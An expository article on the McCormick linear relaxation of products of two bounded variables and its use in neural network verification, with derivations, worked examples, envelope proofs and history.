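# Linear relaxation of the product of two bounded variables in neural network verification

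## Why verifiers need linear bounds on products

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Testing covers only the inputs tried, so even a thorough search can miss failures. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a small image classifier with 200 gradient steps from 10 random starting points, and it still classified the image as an "eight" under the worst perturbation they found. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a "two".

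Most of this literature proves local robustness. Take a classifier, an input $s_0$ that it classifies correctly, and a small region around $s_0$, say all inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of $s_0$ by at most $\epsilon$. For each rival class, the margin $m(s)$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The prediction cannot change inside the region if, for every rival,

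$$\min_{s} m(s) > 0.$$

A binary search over $\epsilon$ then gives the certified radius, the largest perturbation for which the proof goes through.

Finding that minimum exactly is hard. Shmuel and Katz note in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) that the problem is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear activations, which include the most common one, ReLU ($\max(0, z)$). Complete verifiers can answer every such question given enough time, but they can be very slow. Zhang, Weng and colleagues noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) that Reluplex, an early complete solver, could need several hours for a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Solvers have improved since then, but Shmuel and Katz still describe their scalability as limited.

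The alternative is to compute a provable lower bound on the true minimum. If the bound is positive, so is the margin, and the proof is done. This method is sound because the bound holds for every allowed input, but it is incomplete because a negative bound can mean either that the network is unsafe or that the bound is too loose. The gap between the bound and the true minimum therefore matters in practice.

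### From intervals to linear bounds

Interval bound propagation gets such a number with the least computation. The verifier gives every quantity in the network interval bounds, two numbers $l$ and $u$ between which it provably lies, and computes them layer by layer. It applies an increasing activation function to both bounds. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, it multiplies the interval's centre by $W$ and its half-width by $|W|$, the matrix of absolute values. Gowal and colleagues report that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

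Those absolute values are where the trouble comes from, since nothing ever cancels. Take a toy network with one input $s$ in $[-1, 1]$, two hidden values $z_1 = s + 0.5$ and $z_2 = s$, and the margin

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + 0.8.$$

The first ReLU lies in $[0, 1.5]$ and the second in $[0, 1]$, so intervals give $m \ge 0 - 1 + 0.8 = -0.2$. No proof. But the bound pairs the smallest first term with the largest second term, and no single $s$ produces both. (The true minimum is 0.8.)

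Linear bound propagation tracks that dependence. The verifier bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions of that operation's inputs, then substitutes these bounds backwards from the output until only the network's input is left. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is the best-known version. For a ReLU whose argument $z$ ranges over $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, the usual upper bound is the line joining the two endpoints of the graph, $u(z - l)/(u - l)$, and any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound.

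In the toy network the substitution takes two steps. The first one removes the ReLUs. Since the goal is a lower bound on $m$, the signs of the coefficients decide which line to use:

- $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ has coefficient $+1$, so the verifier puts in a lower line. With $\alpha = 1$ that is $z_1$ itself.
- $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ has coefficient $-1$, so making it larger makes $m$ smaller, and the verifier has to put in the upper line, $(z_2 + 1)/2$.

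The second step replaces $z_1$ and $z_2$ by their definitions:

$$m \ge (s + 0.5) - \frac{s + 1}{2} + 0.8 = 0.5s + 0.8.$$

This sign rule is the same at every layer of every network: a positive coefficient calls for the lower bound of the next quantity and a negative one for its upper bound. (For an upper bound on the output, swap the two.)

The remaining function is linear in the input, so its minimum is easy to compute. Over a box of half-width $\epsilon$ around $s_0$, the minimum of $w \cdot s + b$ is $w \cdot s_0 + b - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, because each coordinate can be chosen independently to minimize its own term. For balls in other norms, the dual norm of $w$ replaces the sum. Here the formula gives $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, which is positive, so this proof succeeds, although the one using intervals failed.

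But it succeeded partly because of the choice of line. The flat lower line, $\alpha = 0$, is equally sound but gives $m \ge -0.5s + 0.3$, whose minimum is again $-0.2$. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that most methods pick the pair of lines with the least area between them at each neuron, and that this pair need not give the best bound at the output.

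Two features of this procedure matter for products. First, it needs interval bounds on the inputs of each nonlinear operation before it can construct linear bounds for that operation, so the verifier has to bound the earlier layers first, either with the same backward substitution or with a faster method such as plain interval arithmetic. Second, it uses exactly one lower and one upper linear function per operation. Kern and colleagues point out that this restriction lets verifiers do without a general linear-programming solver, because under mild conditions back-substitution reaches the same bound from the same pairs of constraints, and much faster.

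The method is also modular. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended it from layered networks to arbitrary computation graphs. Each type of operation has one rule that bounds it linearly in terms of its inputs, and the algorithm combines these rules into a final bound that is provably sound. Supporting a new architecture then only requires a good rule for each of its operations, including multiplication.

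### Where two varying quantities meet

Most multiplications in a neural network need no relaxation because they are already linear. In $3x$, for example, the 3 is a trained weight that stays fixed while the input $x$ varies, so substituting through the operation loses no precision.

When both factors of $xy$ depend on the input, substituting their linear expressions no longer gives a linear function. For example, if $x = s_1 + s_2$ and $y = s_1 - s_2$, then $xy = s_1^2 - s_2^2$, and the formula for the minimum of a linear function doesn't apply. Multiplying two such results later in the network raises the degree to four. The verifier therefore has to replace the product with an affine function $ax + by + c$ that bounds it from above or below, and then apply the sign rule to $a$ and $b$ like any other coefficients.

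Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, called this problem cross-nonlinearity when they built what they describe as the first verifier for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It turns up in a good many places:

- In a transformer's attention layers, each score is a sum of query entries times key entries, and the layer's output is a sum of attention weights times values. All four quantities vary with the input. Between the two steps sits the softmax, which divides an exponential by a sum of exponentials, and Shi and colleagues treat division as multiplication by a reciprocal.
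- LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, use gates that scale one signal by another. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) treats the two forms that occur there, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\tanh(y)$ and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,y$.
- Gated feed-forward layers, common in recent language models, compute two projections of the same input and multiply them entry by entry, usually after passing one of them through an activation.
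- Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that itself depends on the input. Shi and colleagues found this so damaging to their bounds that they removed the division from the models in their main experiments.
- Proofs about a network's derivatives run into the chain rule. The derivative of $f(g(s))$ is $f'(g(s)) \cdot g'(s)$, and both factors change with $s$.
- When a network controls a physical system, the equations of motion often contain products. A vehicle with speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ moves along one axis at the rate $v \cos\theta$, and the controller may influence both. *Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* includes a related case from electricity grids, where a network turns power demands into an operating plan for the plants and the constraints to be checked contain sines, squares and products.

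A verifier can also treat a network's weights as variables. Xu and colleagues let the weights vary within a small ball to bound how much the training loss can change around a solution. Every product of a weight and an activation beyond the first layer then has two variable factors.

Some products are easier to bound because both factors depend on the same variable. For example, the activation functions Swish and GELU are $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ and $x \cdot \Phi(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. A verifier can bound each one directly as a function of $x$. Kern and colleagues do this, and warn that splitting such functions into simpler parts can loosen the bounds.

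### The shape of the product

For a product $xy$ of two separate variables, the verifier has the bounds $x \in [l_x, u_x]$ and $y \in [l_y, u_y]$, so the pair $(x, y)$ lies in a rectangle. It needs a lower plane, which is an affine function that is nowhere above $xy$ on the rectangle, and an upper plane, which is an affine function that is nowhere below $xy$ there.

For a convex function of one variable, such as the exponential, both bounds come free. Any tangent lies below the curve and the chord between the endpoints lies above it. For a concave function the roles swap. But $xy$ is neither convex nor concave. Since

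$$xy = \tfrac14 (x + y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x - y)^2,$$

its graph bends upwards along the direction $x = y$ and downwards along $x = -y$, which makes it a saddle.

The tangent plane is the first casualty. At a point $(x_0, y_0)$ it is $y_0 x + x_0 y - x_0 y_0$, and subtracting it from the product leaves

$$xy - (y_0 x + x_0 y - x_0 y_0) = (x - x_0)(y - y_0).$$

The difference between the product and its tangent plane takes both signs around any interior point of contact, so the plane cuts through the surface. On the square $[-1, 1]^2$, the tangent plane at the centre is $z = 0$, which is below the product at the corner $(1, 1)$ and above it at $(1, -1)$. The difference keeps one sign over the whole rectangle only when the point of contact is a corner. The four corner tangents are the McCormick planes, which give two lower bounds and two upper bounds.

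The chord does not carry over directly either. The four corner points of the graph never lie in one plane (unless the rectangle has no area), so a plane through three of them misses the fourth by exactly the rectangle's area, $D = (u_x - l_x)(u_y - l_y)$. Whether the plane passes above or below the fourth point depends on which corner it omits. On the same square, the plane through every corner except $(-1, -1)$ is $x + y - 1$, a lower bound, while the plane through every corner except $(-1, 1)$ is $-x + y + 1$, an upper bound.

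Interval arithmetic avoids the geometry altogether. Fix $y$, and $xy$ is a straight line in $x$, so its extremes sit at the ends of the range of $x$. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the extremes over the rectangle must occur at corners:

$$\min_{a,\,b}\, ab \;\le\; xy \;\le\; \max_{a,\,b}\, ab, \qquad a \in \{l_x, u_x\},\quad b \in \{l_y, u_y\}.$$

Here $a$ is either end of the range of $x$ and $b$ is either end of the range of $y$, giving four corner products. All four are needed because the signs of the endpoints affect which product is largest and which is smallest. With $x$ in $[-1, 2]$ and $y$ in $[-3, 1]$, the largest value, 3, is the product of the two lower ends. The rule is also standard outside neural networks. For instance, *Learning to Design Convex Relaxations for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) uses the corner extremes alongside the McCormick constraints.

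As a statement about the range of $xy$ over the rectangle, this interval cannot be improved. What it throws away is how the product varies with $x$ and $y$, and later layers may need that. Let $x$ lie in $[1, 3]$ and $y$ in $[2, 4]$, and suppose that the next layer computes $xy - 3x$. The interval rule puts the product between 2 and 12, so the best it can say is $2 - 9 = -7$. Now use the lower plane $2x + y - 2$, which is valid because $xy - (2x + y - 2) = (x - 1)(y - 2) \ge 0$. Substituting it gives

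$$xy - 3x \ge -x + y - 2 \ge -3,$$

and $-3$ is the true minimum, at $x = 3$, $y = 2$. The plane retained the fact that the product grows with $x$, and that growth offset most of the $-3x$.

A plane over the rectangle ignores any dependence between $x$ and $y$ through the input. If both equal $s$, for example, their product is $s^2$, which is never negative, but the rectangle can contain pairs of opposite sign, whose product is negative. The bound is still sound but less tight.

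On networks that nobody trained with verification in mind, the loss from using intervals throughout can be enormous. Shi and colleagues perturbed one word's embedding in sentiment classifiers and compared average certified radii over ten sentences from the Yelp review dataset, with every coordinate of the embedding free to move by up to $\epsilon$:

| Transformer layers | Radius with intervals | Radius with linear bounds |
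|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.006 |

Each extra layer shrank the average radius certified with interval bounds by a factor of several hundred or more. The comparison changes the bounds on every operation, including exponentials and ReLUs, so it does not show how much of the reduction is due to multiplication alone. The linear bounds are not close to exact either. For the three-layer model, searching the vocabulary for the nearest word that flips the prediction gave an upper bound of 0.187 on the average radius, about thirty times the radius the linear bounds certified.

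Xu and colleagues saw a similar gap when they allowed one word of a sentence to be swapped for a synonym. On a normally trained transformer, intervals verified 0.6% of test sentences and linear bounds verified 65.0%. On a normally trained LSTM, however, linear bounds verified none. Training against the bounds changed the results for both architectures. For transformers trained this way, intervals verified 76.6% and a hybrid of intervals and linear bounds verified 77.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell by a few points.

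## The four planes that enclose a product on a rectangle

Inside the rectangle, the four distances to the ends of the ranges, $x - l_x$, $u_x - x$, $y - l_y$ and $u_y - y$, are never negative. Neither is the product of any two of them, and the McCormick planes follow from that alone. Start with the distances to the two lower ends:

$$(x - l_x)(y - l_y) = xy - l_y x - l_x y + l_x l_y \ge 0.$$

Moving everything except $xy$ to the other side gives $xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$, which is the lower plane $L_1$. There are four ways to pair a distance in $x$ with a distance in $y$, and each gives one plane:

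| Non-negative product | Plane | Corner it misses |
|---|---|---|
| $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ | $L_1 = l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$ | $(u_x, u_y)$ |
| $(u_x - x)(u_y - y)$ | $L_2 = u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$ | $(l_x, l_y)$ |
| $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ | $U_1 = u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$ | $(u_x, l_y)$ |
| $(u_x - x)(y - l_y)$ | $U_2 = l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$ | $(l_x, u_y)$ |

In the last two rows the expansion contains $-xy$, so the inequality comes out as an upper bound.

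The gap between $xy$ and each plane is the product in the first column. For example, $xy - L_1 = (x - l_x)(y - l_y)$. This is zero wherever $x = l_x$ or $y = l_y$, so $L_1$ touches the surface along two edges of the rectangle, which contain three of its corners. At the fourth corner, both factors are largest and the gap is $D$. The other planes behave the same way, each touching the surface at a different set of three corners.

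The four planes are guaranteed to enclose $xy$ only on the rectangle. If $x$ were below $l_x$ and $y$ above $l_y$, the product of distances $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ would be negative and $L_1$ would lie above $xy$. The planes are therefore sound only if the interval bounds that the verifier builds them from are sound.

### A worked rectangle

Let $x$ lie in $[-1, 3]$ and $y$ in $[2, 4]$. The sides have lengths 4 and 2, so $D = 8$, and the formulas give

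$$L_1 = 2x - y + 2, \quad L_2 = 4x + 3y - 12, \quad U_1 = 4x - y + 4, \quad U_2 = 2x + 3y - 6.$$

| Point $(x, y)$ | $xy$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 2)$ | −2 | −2 | −10 | −2 | −2 |
| $(-1, 4)$ | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| $(3, 2)$ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| $(3, 4)$ | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| $(1, 3)$, the centre | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Each plane differs from the product by 8 at the corner it misses, and all four differ from it by 2 at the centre. Interval arithmetic allows any value from −4 to 12 at every point of the rectangle.

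The planes differ away from the centre. At $(0, 2.5)$ the product is 0, $L_1$ gives −0.5 and $L_2$ gives −4.5, so $L_1$ is a much better lower bound there. Near the corner $(3, 4)$, $L_2$ is better. Taking the higher of the two at each point gives $\max(L_1, L_2)$, a surface made of two flat pieces that meet along a crease. The upper planes combine into $\min(U_1, U_2)$ in the same way.

### Why no convex enclosure is tighter

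These two creased surfaces are the envelopes of $xy$ on the rectangle. The convex envelope of a function is the highest convex function that is nowhere above it, and the concave envelope is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below it. The proof uses only the values of $xy$ at the corners.

It helps to measure position as a fraction of each range:

$$p = \frac{x - l_x}{u_x - l_x}, \qquad q = \frac{y - l_y}{u_y - l_y}.$$

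Both $p$ and $q$ run from 0 to 1. The gaps of $L_1$ and $L_2$ become $Dpq$ and $D(1-p)(1-q)$, and the first is no larger than the second exactly when $p + q \le 1$. So $L_1$ is the higher of the two lower planes on the triangle next to the corner $(l_x, l_y)$, $L_2$ is the higher one on the opposite triangle, and the crease where they meet runs along the diagonal between the two triangles.

Now let $\varphi$ be any convex function that is nowhere above $xy$ on the rectangle, and take a point with $p + q \le 1$. The point is a weighted average of the three corners of its triangle, with weights $1 - p - q$, $p$ and $q$. Convexity keeps $\varphi$ at or below the same average of its corner values, and at each corner $\varphi$ is at most $xy$:

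$$\begin{aligned}
\varphi(x, y) &\le (1-p-q)\,\varphi(l_x, l_y) + p\,\varphi(u_x, l_y) + q\,\varphi(l_x, u_y) \\
&\le (1-p-q)\,l_x l_y + p\,u_x l_y + q\,l_x u_y \;=\; L_1(x, y).
\end{aligned}$$

The last equality holds because $L_1$ is affine and agrees with $xy$ at those three corners. The same argument gives $\varphi \le L_2$ on the other triangle, so no convex lower bound exceeds $\max(L_1, L_2)$ anywhere. Since $\max(L_1, L_2)$ is convex and a valid lower bound, it is the envelope. For the upper side, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed and the rectangle cut along the other diagonal, $p = q$.

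The solid between the two envelopes is a tetrahedron whose four corners are the corner points of the graph. Any convex set that contains the graph must contain those four points and therefore the whole tetrahedron, so no convex enclosure of the graph over the rectangle is tighter. *A Simplicial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Solving Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs* (Linderoth, 2004) also gives the envelopes in terms of the corners. The convex envelope at $(x, y)$ is the smallest weighted average of the four corner products, over all non-negative weights that sum to 1 and average the rectangle's corners to $(x, y)$. The concave envelope is the largest such average.

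The result extends to dot products. If each variable in $x_1y_1 + \dots + x_ny_n$ has its own interval and appears in only one product, the convex envelope of the sum is the sum of the products' convex envelopes. *Jointly Constrained Bilinear Programming* (Al-Khayyal, 1986) uses this formula. Relaxing such a dot product term by term therefore loses no tightness when the only information available is one interval per variable. A verifier usually has more information than this, because the entries in a network depend on a common input.

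### Where the planes came from

The planes are much older than neural network verification. In *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs*, McCormick (1976) sought the global minimum of functions that can have many local minima. He considered only "factorable" problems, whose functions are built from functions of one variable by adding, multiplying and composing, and gave a computable way to construct a tight convex problem whose solution underestimates the original. If the underestimate over a region is higher than a value found elsewhere, the region cannot contain the global minimum, so the search can drop it. A verifier uses a bound in much the same way when it accepts a positive lower bound on the margin.

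A later report shows the product step at work. McCormick (1985), in *Global Solutions to Factorable Nonlinear Optimization Problems Using Separable Programming Techniques*, bounded $\sin(x_1)\,e^{-x_2/2}$ with both variables between 0 and 10. Call the factors $a$ and $b$. The sine lies in $[-1, 1]$ and the exponential in $[c, 1]$, where $c = e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$, so

$$ab \ge ca - b + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad ab \ge a + b - 1.$$

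These are $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the rectangle of $a$ and $b$. He then replaced the sine and $-b$ by their own convex envelopes and took the larger of the two results. He bounded the one remaining term of the full objective separately. The resulting convex function had its minimum at $x_1 = 4.66$, $x_2 = 0$, close to the true minimizer at $x_1 = 3\pi/2 \approx 4.71$, $x_2 = 0$.

The proof that the planes are best possible came later. Linderoth credits McCormick with the linear relaxation and *Jointly Constrained Biconvex Programming* (Al-Khayyal and Falk, 1983) with the convex envelope. The concave envelope is credited to later work by Al-Khayyal. The 1983 paper also gives an algorithm based on the formula. As Al-Khayyal describes it, the algorithm minimizes a convex function plus a sum of products. It replaces the products with their envelopes and solves the resulting convex problem, then picks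 one pair of variables, cuts their rectangle into four at a chosen point, and repeats on the pieces. In general, it is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

Global optimization solvers adopted the idea. The standard linear relaxation, as Rahimian and Mehrotra (2020) describe it, introduces a new variable $w$ and relaxes the equation $w = xy$. With McCormick's relaxation, the solver requires $w \ge L_1$, $w \ge L_2$, $w \le U_1$ and $w \le U_2$. Linderoth notes that a solver can omit the lower or the upper pair, depending on the signs of the coefficients on $w$. Linear bound propagation uses the same sign rule. He also describes BARON, a commercial solver, as using envelopes much as Al-Khayyal and Falk did, together with range reduction and careful branching. In *Global Optimization with BARON*, Sahinidis lists McCormick's 1976 paper among the sources of the branch-and-bound approach.

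By the envelope theorem, no convex relaxation of the product of two variables on a rectangle is tighter than McCormick's. *Multi-Variate McCormick Relaxations* (2012) derives a rule for products that is at least as tight as McCormick's and often tighter, but it applies to products of two functions. Those factors have already been relaxed, and the new rule can combine their relaxations more tightly.

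### How large the gap is

On the triangle $p + q \le 1$, the gap of the convex envelope is $Dpq$. For a given sum $p + q$, the product $pq$ is largest when $p = q$, so it is at most $1/4$, a value it reaches only at $p = q = 1/2$. By symmetry, the other triangle has the same maximum, so the largest gap is $D/4$, at the centre of the rectangle.

For the mean gap, integrate over one triangle and double the result:

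$$2D\int_0^1\!\int_0^{1-p} pq \, dq\, dp = D\int_0^1 p(1-p)^2\, dp = \frac{D}{12}.$$

The concave envelope has the same worst and mean gaps. In the worked rectangle, the worst gap is 2 and the mean gap is about 0.67. The average height of the tetrahedron is the sum of the two envelopes' mean gaps, $D/6$ or about 1.33, whereas the interval $[-4, 12]$ is 16 high everywhere.

A single McCormick plane is looser than the envelope. The gap of $L_1$ is $Dpq$ over the entire rectangle. It reaches $D$ at the missed corner and averages $D/4$, three times the mean gap of the envelope. This matters because linear bound propagation carries only one lower and one upper plane per product. Shi and colleagues use $L_1$ and $U_1$. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) start from all four planes in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, but note that carrying the maximum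 and minimum through a transformer would make the number of planes grow exponentially.

All of these gaps are proportional to $D$, the product of the two widths. Moving the rectangle, even far from the origin, changes the planes but not the gaps. Rectangles with different shapes but the same area, such as 8 by 1 and 4 by 2, have the same worst and mean gaps.

If one factor is fixed, $D = 0$ and the error is zero, as expected for multiplication by a constant. The error is also small when one factor varies very little, even if the other varies a lot.

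Halving one range halves the gap, and halving both divides it by four. Splitting the ranges therefore tightens the relaxation, but it creates more cases to check. The same scaling explains why the planes are much tighter than intervals for small perturbations. If $x$ is within 0.1 of 3 and $y$ is within 0.1 of 2, the interval for the product runs from 5.51 to 6.51, a width of 1, while the envelopes are never more than 0.01 from $xy$. If both perturbations are ten times smaller, the interval width also falls by a factor of ten, but the envelope gap falls by a factor of a hundred. In a deep network, if looser bounds from the earlier layers double both ranges, the gap quadruples.

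Not every sensible relaxation shrinks in this way. In his 1985 report McCormick also describes an old trick for removing products: write $x = z_1 + z_2$ and $y = z_1 - z_2$, so that $xy = z_1^2 - z_2^2$. For a lower bound, one could keep $z_1^2$, which is convex, and replace $z_2^2$ by its chord. A chord over an interval of width $w$ lies at most $w^2/4$ above the square, and $z_2 = (x - y)/2$ has an interval of width $(w_x + w_y)/2$, where $w_x$ and $w_y$ are the widths of the ranges of $x$ and $y$. The worst gap is then

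$$\frac{(w_x + w_y)^2}{16}.$$

This gap is never less than $w_x w_y/4 = D/4$, as it must be if the envelope is optimal, and it equals $D/4$ when the widths are equal. For the rectangle in the worked example it is 2.25 instead of 2, a small difference. But if $y$ is fixed and $x$ keeps its range of width 4, the gap is still 1, while the McCormick planes have no gap.

### When the two factors are the same variable

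The envelope theorem assumes that every pair $(x, y)$ in the rectangle can occur. The product $x \cdot x$ violates this assumption because only pairs on the diagonal $y = x$ can occur. Layer normalisation, for example, computes such squares as part of the variance.

Let $x$ lie in $[l, u]$ and apply the product rule anyway, so that $D = (u - l)^2$. Setting $y = x$ in the four formulas gives

$$L_1 = 2lx - l^2, \qquad L_2 = 2ux - u^2, \qquad U_1 = U_2 = (l + u)x - lu.$$

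When both factors are the same variable $x$, both upper planes reduce to the chord of $x^2$, which is the tightest concave upper bound. The lower planes $L_1$ and $L_2$ become the tangents at the two ends of the interval, although a tangent at any point would be a valid lower bound because $x^2$ is convex. On $[-1, 1]$ these tangents are $-2x - 1$ and $2x - 1$. Both give a lower bound of $-1$ at $x = 0$, even though $x^2$ is never negative, while the tangent at the midpoint gives a lower bound of 0 everywhere.

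Over the interval, the tangent at one end has a worst gap of $(u - l)^2$ and a mean gap of $(u - l)^2/3$. The midpoint tangent has a worst gap of $(u - l)^2/4$ and a mean gap of $(u - l)^2/12$, the same as the two-piece bound $\max(L_1, L_2)$. A verifier should therefore treat $x \cdot x$ as a function of one variable and use the product rule only for factors that can differ. The product rule is still sound for squares, and Linderoth's basic linear relaxation applies the four inequalities to them as it does to all other products.

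Between independent factors and identical ones there are cases where a verifier knows something about how $x$ and $y$ are related. Suppose both lie in $[0, 1]$ and $y$ never exceeds $x$, which cuts the square down to a triangle. Linderoth derives the convex envelope of $xy$ on it:

$$\frac{y^2}{1 + y - x}.$$

At $x = 1/2$, $y = 1/4$, the product is 0.125, while this envelope gives about 0.083 and the McCormick planes give 0. On the diagonal $x = y$ the envelope equals $y^2$, so it is exact for squares, where the product rule's lower bound is loose. The envelope is curved, so linear bound propagation would have to replace it with one of its tangent planes. *On the computation of convex envelopes for bivariate functions through KKT conditions* (Locatelli, 2016) gives a procedure for finding the convex envelope of $xy$ on any polygon.

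## Choosing one lower and one upper plane

Linear bound propagation gives up the tighter two-plane envelope and carries one plane per side, because the number of planes multiplies whenever a verifier adds products. Say that two products have the lower planes $A_1, A_2$ and $B_1, B_2$. Then the lower bound on their sum is

$$\max(A_1, A_2) + \max(B_1, B_2) = \max(A_1 + B_1,\; A_1 + B_2,\; A_2 + B_1,\; A_2 + B_2),$$

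which is a maximum of four planes, and each further product doubles the number. The transformers that Shi and colleagues verified divide a hidden size of 256 among 4 attention heads. One attention score is therefore a sum of 64 products, and its lower bound would need $2^{64}$ planes, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

A linear-programming solver avoids this growth because it can keep both planes as separate constraints. *Fast and Complete* (2020) draws the same contrast for a ReLU: a linear program keeps the full triangle around the graph, while bound propagation keeps one line below it and one above. But the solver then needs a variable for every product, and attention has a lot of products. For a sentence of 32 words, one layer of these transformers can contain more than half a million products of two varying factors. Shi and colleagues therefore wanted a formula that gives both planes directly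 from the ends of the two intervals, at a constant cost per product. (Earlier work on LSTMs had searched for the planes by gradient descent, which they considered too slow for attention.)

### Minimizing the mean gap

Their criterion is the mean gap. Among all valid lower planes, they look for the one with the smallest average distance to $xy$ over the rectangle, which is the two-variable version of the least-area rule for activation functions. Since the integral of $xy$ does not depend on the plane, they can equally well maximize the integral of the plane,

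$$V = \int_{l_x}^{u_x}\!\int_{l_y}^{u_y} (ax + by + c)\, dy\, dx,$$

subject to $F(x, y) = xy - (ax + by + c) \ge 0$ on the rectangle.

The proof starts with two reductions. The best plane must touch the surface at some point $(x_0, y_0)$, because otherwise one could raise $c$ and get a larger $V$. And it is enough to check $F \ge 0$ at the four corners. The partial derivatives of $F$ are $y - a$ and $x - b$, so both vanish only at $(b, a)$, and there $F$ has a saddle, not a minimum. Along an edge $F$ is a linear function of one variable, so its smallest value is at an end. (The printed proof has a slip here: it claims that $F$ is lower at $(l_x, l_y)$ than at the saddle. It is higher there, and the lower corners are $(l_x, u_y)$ and $(u_x, l_y)$. The conclusion still holds.)

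Now suppose that the plane touches the surface on the edge $x_0 = l_x$. At the two ends of that edge, the condition $F \ge 0$ becomes

$$(l_x - b)(l_y - y_0) \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (l_x - b)(u_y - y_0) \ge 0.$$

Since $y_0$ lies between $l_y$ and $u_y$, the factors $l_y - y_0$ and $u_y - y_0$ have opposite signs, which forces $b = l_x$. The two remaining corners then require $a \le l_y$ and $a \le u_y$. Because $V$ grows with $a$, the best choice is $a = l_y$, and the plane is $L_1$. If the plane touches the surface on the opposite edge, $x_0 = u_x$, the same steps lead to $b = u_x$ and $a = u_y$, which is $L_2$. Both planes have

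$$V = \frac{D}{2}\,(u_x l_y + l_x u_y).$$

The two lower planes tie under this criterion, so Shi and colleagues "simply adopt the first one", $L_1$. They also choose $U_1$ as the upper plane, since $U_1$ and $U_2$ tie in the same way. *3DVerifier* (2022), a verifier for networks that process 3D point clouds, repeats the derivation and also chooses $L_1$.

The published pair is therefore a convention, and a lopsided one. The distance between its two planes is

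$$U_1 - L_1 = (u_y - l_y)(x - l_x),$$

which is zero all along the edge $x = l_x$ and $D$ all along the opposite edge. Nothing about multiplication singles out the lower end of $x$. Exchanging the names of the two factors cannot change their product, but it turns $U_1$ into $U_2$, and the pair becomes exact on the edge $y = l_y$ instead.

### The same minimum from the corner gaps

There is a shorter argument, and it finds more planes. Write $g_{ll}$, $g_{lu}$, $g_{ul}$ and $g_{uu}$ for the gaps of a lower plane at the corners $(l_x, l_y)$, $(l_x, u_y)$, $(u_x, l_y)$ and $(u_x, u_y)$. The plane contributes the same amount to $g_{ll} + g_{uu}$ as to $g_{lu} + g_{ul}$, because both pairs of corners contain each end of each range once. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves only the corner products, $l_x l_y + u_x u_y - l_x u_y - u_x l_y = D$. Hence, for every plane,

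$$g_{ll} + g_{uu} = D + g_{lu} + g_{ul}.$$

The rectangle $[-1, 3] \times [2, 4]$, where $D = 8$, provides a check. The constant $-4$ is a valid lower plane with $a = b = 0$. Its gaps are 2 at $(-1, 2)$, 16 at $(3, 4)$, 0 at $(-1, 4)$ and 10 at $(3, 2)$, and $2 + 16 = 8 + 0 + 10$.

With one variable held fixed, the gap is linear in the other, so its mean over the rectangle is simply the average of the four corner gaps. Together with the identity, this gives

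$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{D}{4} + \frac{g_{lu} + g_{ul}}{2}.$$

A valid lower plane has no negative gaps, so its mean gap is at least $D/4$. (The constant $-4$ has a mean gap of 7, against a minimum of 2.) A plane attains the minimum exactly when $g_{lu} = g_{ul} = 0$, that is, when it passes through the surface's corner points above $(l_x, u_y)$ and $(u_x, l_y)$. The other two gaps then add up to $D$, so they are $g_{ll} = \lambda D$ and $g_{uu} = (1 - \lambda) D$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Three corner values determine a plane, and the plane with these values is

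$$(1 - \lambda) L_1 + \lambda L_2.$$

The planes with the least mean gap are thus exactly the interpolated planes. $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two ends of the family.

The longer derivation finds only these ends because the step that forces $b = l_x$ is valid only when $y_0$ lies strictly between $l_y$ and $u_y$. An interpolated plane with $0 < \lambda < 1$ touches the surface only at two corners. At $y_0 = u_y$, one of the two inequalities reduces to $0 \ge 0$, so $b$ can be larger than $l_x$. The minimum that Shi and colleagues report is still correct.

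*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) interpolated between the two solutions to get an adjustable parameter, and noted that a weighted average of two sound bounds is sound. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) added that the mean gap is linear in the bound, so a weighted average of two optimal planes is also optimal. The gaps at the corners show that no plane outside this family of averages is optimal.

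These papers all use $\alpha$ for the parameter, but its definition differs. In *Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, $\alpha$ is the weight on $L_1$, so $\lambda = 1 - \alpha$. Huang and colleagues let $\alpha$ range from $-1$, which gives $L_1$, to $1$, which gives $L_2$, so $\lambda = (1 + \alpha)/2$. Liu and colleagues use $\alpha$ for $\lambda$ itself.

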